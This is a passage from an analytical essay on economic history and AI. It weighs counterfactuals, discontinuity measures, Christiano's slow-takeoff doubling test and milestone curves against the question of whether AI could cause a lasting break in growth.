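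The numbers fit less well than the ranking. To match the Old World's density, growth has to rise by 3.35 percentage points for every billion people, about six times as much as in Kremer's main regression on world population. At that rate, the Old World would have been growing by about 1.4% a year in 1500, whereas on the standard figures the world grew by about 0.25% a year in the following century. The comparison is some evidence that size helps, but it doesn't show that size alone could have produced industrialisation.

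### Would another technology have served?

Even when growth rises after people adopt a technology, they might have managed nearly as well without it. In the 1960s, the economic historian Robert Fogel tested the common claim that railways were indispensable to American growth. He worked out what it would have cost in 1890 to move the same farm goods by water and wagon, allowing for several thousand miles of canals that Americans could have built instead. The extra cost came to less than 3% of national income, or about a year's growth.

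His method needs detailed prices for both the technology and its substitutes, and it assumes that people would have shipped roughly the same goods between the same places. Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck later estimated the effect from land values, which reflect how easily a farm can reach its markets. They found that removing the railways would have cut the value of American farmland by 60%, and that building more canals would have prevented little of that loss. But the annual loss would have been only about 3% of national income.

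Fogel's question applies to every case, but only the recent ones have the prices needed to answer it. In 1800, Britain could have used more water power instead of Watt's engine at little cost. Foraging, by contrast, could never have fed as many people as farming. The substitutes for AI are ordinary software and more human workers. If they could achieve similar results for slightly more money, AI's effect on growth would be small.

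### How sudden was the change?

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If it now stands at 800, it has gained 100 years' worth of progress in five years, so it is 95 years ahead of the trend.

The researchers examined 38 trends and found 15 with at least one jump of a century or more. They judged that only ten events had clearly caused such a jump. Since they looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, such jumps are probably less common in trends generally.

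Most of the jumps were in narrow technical measures. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic put message speed about 2,000 years ahead of its trend. Nuclear weapons put the energy released per kilogram of explosive about 7,000 years ahead, but were not clearly more cost-effective than other explosives. Of 16 trends in product features, such as the size of ships, 11 had a jump of at least a century, but none of the six trends in how well products served their purpose did. A sudden advance on an AI benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change in the economy.

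The measure also depends on the assumed trend. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth was hyperbolic. The jump needed to equal a century of progress varies with the growth rate. When the economy grew by 0.05% a year, a century's growth was about 5%, so recovery from a famine could count as a large jump. At the recent rate of 3.7% a year, output would have to rise nearly fortyfold to equal a century's growth.

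A jump is a one-off gain unless the trend afterwards is also steeper. AI Impacts estimates that the trend for books did become steeper, with production in western Europe doubling every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years afterwards.

Paul Christiano's test applies directly to world output. He calls a change slow if output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, or over eight years before it doubles in two years. On a smooth curve, the slower doubling nearly always comes first. Each doubling takes half as long as the last on von Foerster's curve and about 68% as long on Roodman's. A change would not count as slow only if the next doubling took less than a quarter as long as the last.

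AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* applied the test to estimates of past output, mostly De Long's, and found two exceptions. Output doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, though it had apparently never before doubled within 24,000 years. It doubled again between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had not previously doubled within 4,000 years. The estimates for these periods are among the least reliable in the series. If the population in 4000 BC had been nine million instead of seven million, the second exception would start about a thousand years earlier.

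Industrialisation counts as slow under this test because slower doublings always came before faster ones. The test can therefore miss a lasting break that takes centuries to spread around the world. The threshold is also high today. The fastest doubling so far took about 15 years, during the post-war boom, so to count as another exception, output would now have to double in less than four years, growing about 19% a year, with no intermediate doubling.

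The forum post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* objects that AI could develop gradually and still fail Christiano's test, because its share of the economy might be too small to notice until shortly before it transformed everything. A reply works through a simple case in which AI's output is added to what people produce and triples every year. Total output first doubles in a single year when AI goes from producing as much as people do to producing three times as much. Over the previous four years, AI's output rises from almost nothing to match people's, so the economy has already doubled once and passes the test.

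If AI's output grew tenfold a year, total output would start its first one-year doubling when AI produced only an eighth as much as people, and no slower doubling would have come first. A slower doubling would come first if AI's output grew by less than about a tripling each year. Weak links complicate this, because AI's output can't simply be added to people's when the economy needs both.

### Lists of milestones

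Some writers measure acceleration by counting important events. The inventor Ray Kurzweil plotted milestones from the beginning of life to the computer, and found that the gaps between them kept shrinking. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, analysed one of Kurzweil's lists, which came from the forecaster Theodore Modis. He divided one by the gap to the next milestone to get a rate of milestones per year, then fitted a curve:

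milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − year)

The curve fits almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.999, where 1 would mean no error. It is hyperbolic, although Kurzweil had called the pattern exponential. It reaches infinity in 2029, and the curve for a separate list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov does so in 2027. Korotayev thinks progress will begin to slow down around these dates, not explode.

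A list like this can show acceleration even if there was none. People remember recent events in finer detail, so they might list the computer and the internet separately but treat the thousands of inventions behind farming as one milestone. If important inventions had always arrived once a century, a historian might still pick one each from 8,000, 4,000, 2,000, 1,000 and 500 years ago. The gaps between them would halve each time, and the curve would head towards infinity around the historian's own lifetime. The gaps in Korotayev's formula follow almost the same rule, since each is about half the time remaining until 2029.

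The near-perfect fit is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the milestones span billions of years. On a logarithmic scale that wide, a curve that is typically wrong by a factor of two can still have an R² of about 0.98. Lists by different authors share the same perspective on the past, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

The bias may affect the list of 24 general-purpose technologies too, since eight of them date from after 1900. A fairer list would need a rule, fixed in advance, for how important an event must be and when to count several inventions as one. Another check would be whether the entries in lists made in 1800 or 1900 also get closer together towards the date of the list.

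Even an unbiased list wouldn't show what comes next. Modis believes that the acceleration is the middle of an S-curve, which rises quickly and then levels off. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) reports Kurzweil's reply that he and Modis disagree only about how long the levelling off will take. Fisher and Severini are sceptical of both men because each assumes that one shape suits very different processes. Modis once fitted an S-curve to internet use and predicted that it would stabilise at around 72% of people, but in the United States it has passed 90%.

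### The cases side by side

The table compares the main cases. "Independent origins" means places where people developed a technology without copying it from others.

| Case | Timing | What grew faster | Delay | Independent origins | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | Widespread 350,000–200,000 years ago | Neither population nor income, visibly | Unknown | Unknown | No effect to follow |
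| Language | At least 135,000 years ago | Neither, visibly | Tens of thousands of years or more | Unknown | No effect to follow |
| Farming | From 9500 BC | Population | Centuries after arrival, but millennia after first planting | At least seven | Thousands of years, with local reversals |
| Printing | From about 1450 | Population of some cities | Under a century | One in Europe | Mostly a one-off gain |
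| Industrialisation | 1600 to 1830 | Population, then income | About 80 years for steam | One | About two centuries so far |
| Electricity | From the 1880s | Income | About 40 years | Spread by copying | About half a century |
| Computing | From the 1970s | Income | About 20 years | Spread by copying | About a decade |
| AI | 2020s | Neither, visibly | Too early to say | Spreading by copying | Too early to say |

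Farming began separately in seven places, so the rise in population is unlikely to have been a coincidence. But all seven origins came after the ice age, so the climate could have contributed to each of them. Industrialisation began in only one place, so coincidence is harder to rule out.

The delays are harder to compare than they look in the table, because each depends on the event chosen as its start. Steam's delay starts with Watt's patent, and electricity's with the first commercial power stations. If steam's started with Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712, it would be well over a century. AI's delay could likewise start with the first neural networks in the 1950s or with ChatGPT in 2022.

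### Recognising a break caused by AI

The best place to look is income per head in the leading economies, where catch-up growth can't be mistaken for a break. The larger the rise from the usual 2% or so a year, the sooner we could detect it. Suppose growth normally varies by about two percentage points from year to year, and one year's variation doesn't affect the next. The table shows how many years of data economists would need to be reasonably sure (two standard errors) that the average had risen.

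| New average growth | Years of data needed |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 64 |
| 3% | 16 |
| 4% | 4 |
| 6% | 1 |

A single year of 6% growth could be a rebound from a recession, so even a large break would take a few years to confirm, and a small one could go unnoticed for a lifetime.

A fast-growing sector might give earlier warning. In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Christiano imagines an automated part of the economy that doubles every year or two. When it makes up a tenth of the economy, it adds about five percentage points to annual growth, and a year or two later it adds ten. If it doubled every two years, then about seven years before reaching a tenth it would have made up only about 1% of the economy and added less than half a point to growth. Fast growth in spending on data centres wouldn't count as this kind of warning.

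Faster growth would still have to last, because the computing boom faded within about a decade, and even the longer surge that began with electrification eventually faded.

Economists can't tell from growth figures alone whether AI is a separate process or the last stage of automation, because automation could also speed up growth sharply as machines took over the last remaining tasks. They would need to know how AI takes on new work and who does the research that improves it. If engineers still have to adapt AI to each job, and people still do the research, AI is continuing the automation that began with industrialisation. It would be a new process if AI systems learned new jobs without engineers adapting them, and kept improving at the same pace or faster while the number of human researchers stayed flat or fell.

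The strongest evidence that growth will continue as before would be widespread use of AI without faster growth. Slow growth in the 2020s is only weak evidence, because steam and electricity took a long time to raise growth. It would be much stronger evidence if income per head in the leading economies were still growing by about 2% a year after most firms had reorganised around AI, as most American factories had around electricity by 1929.
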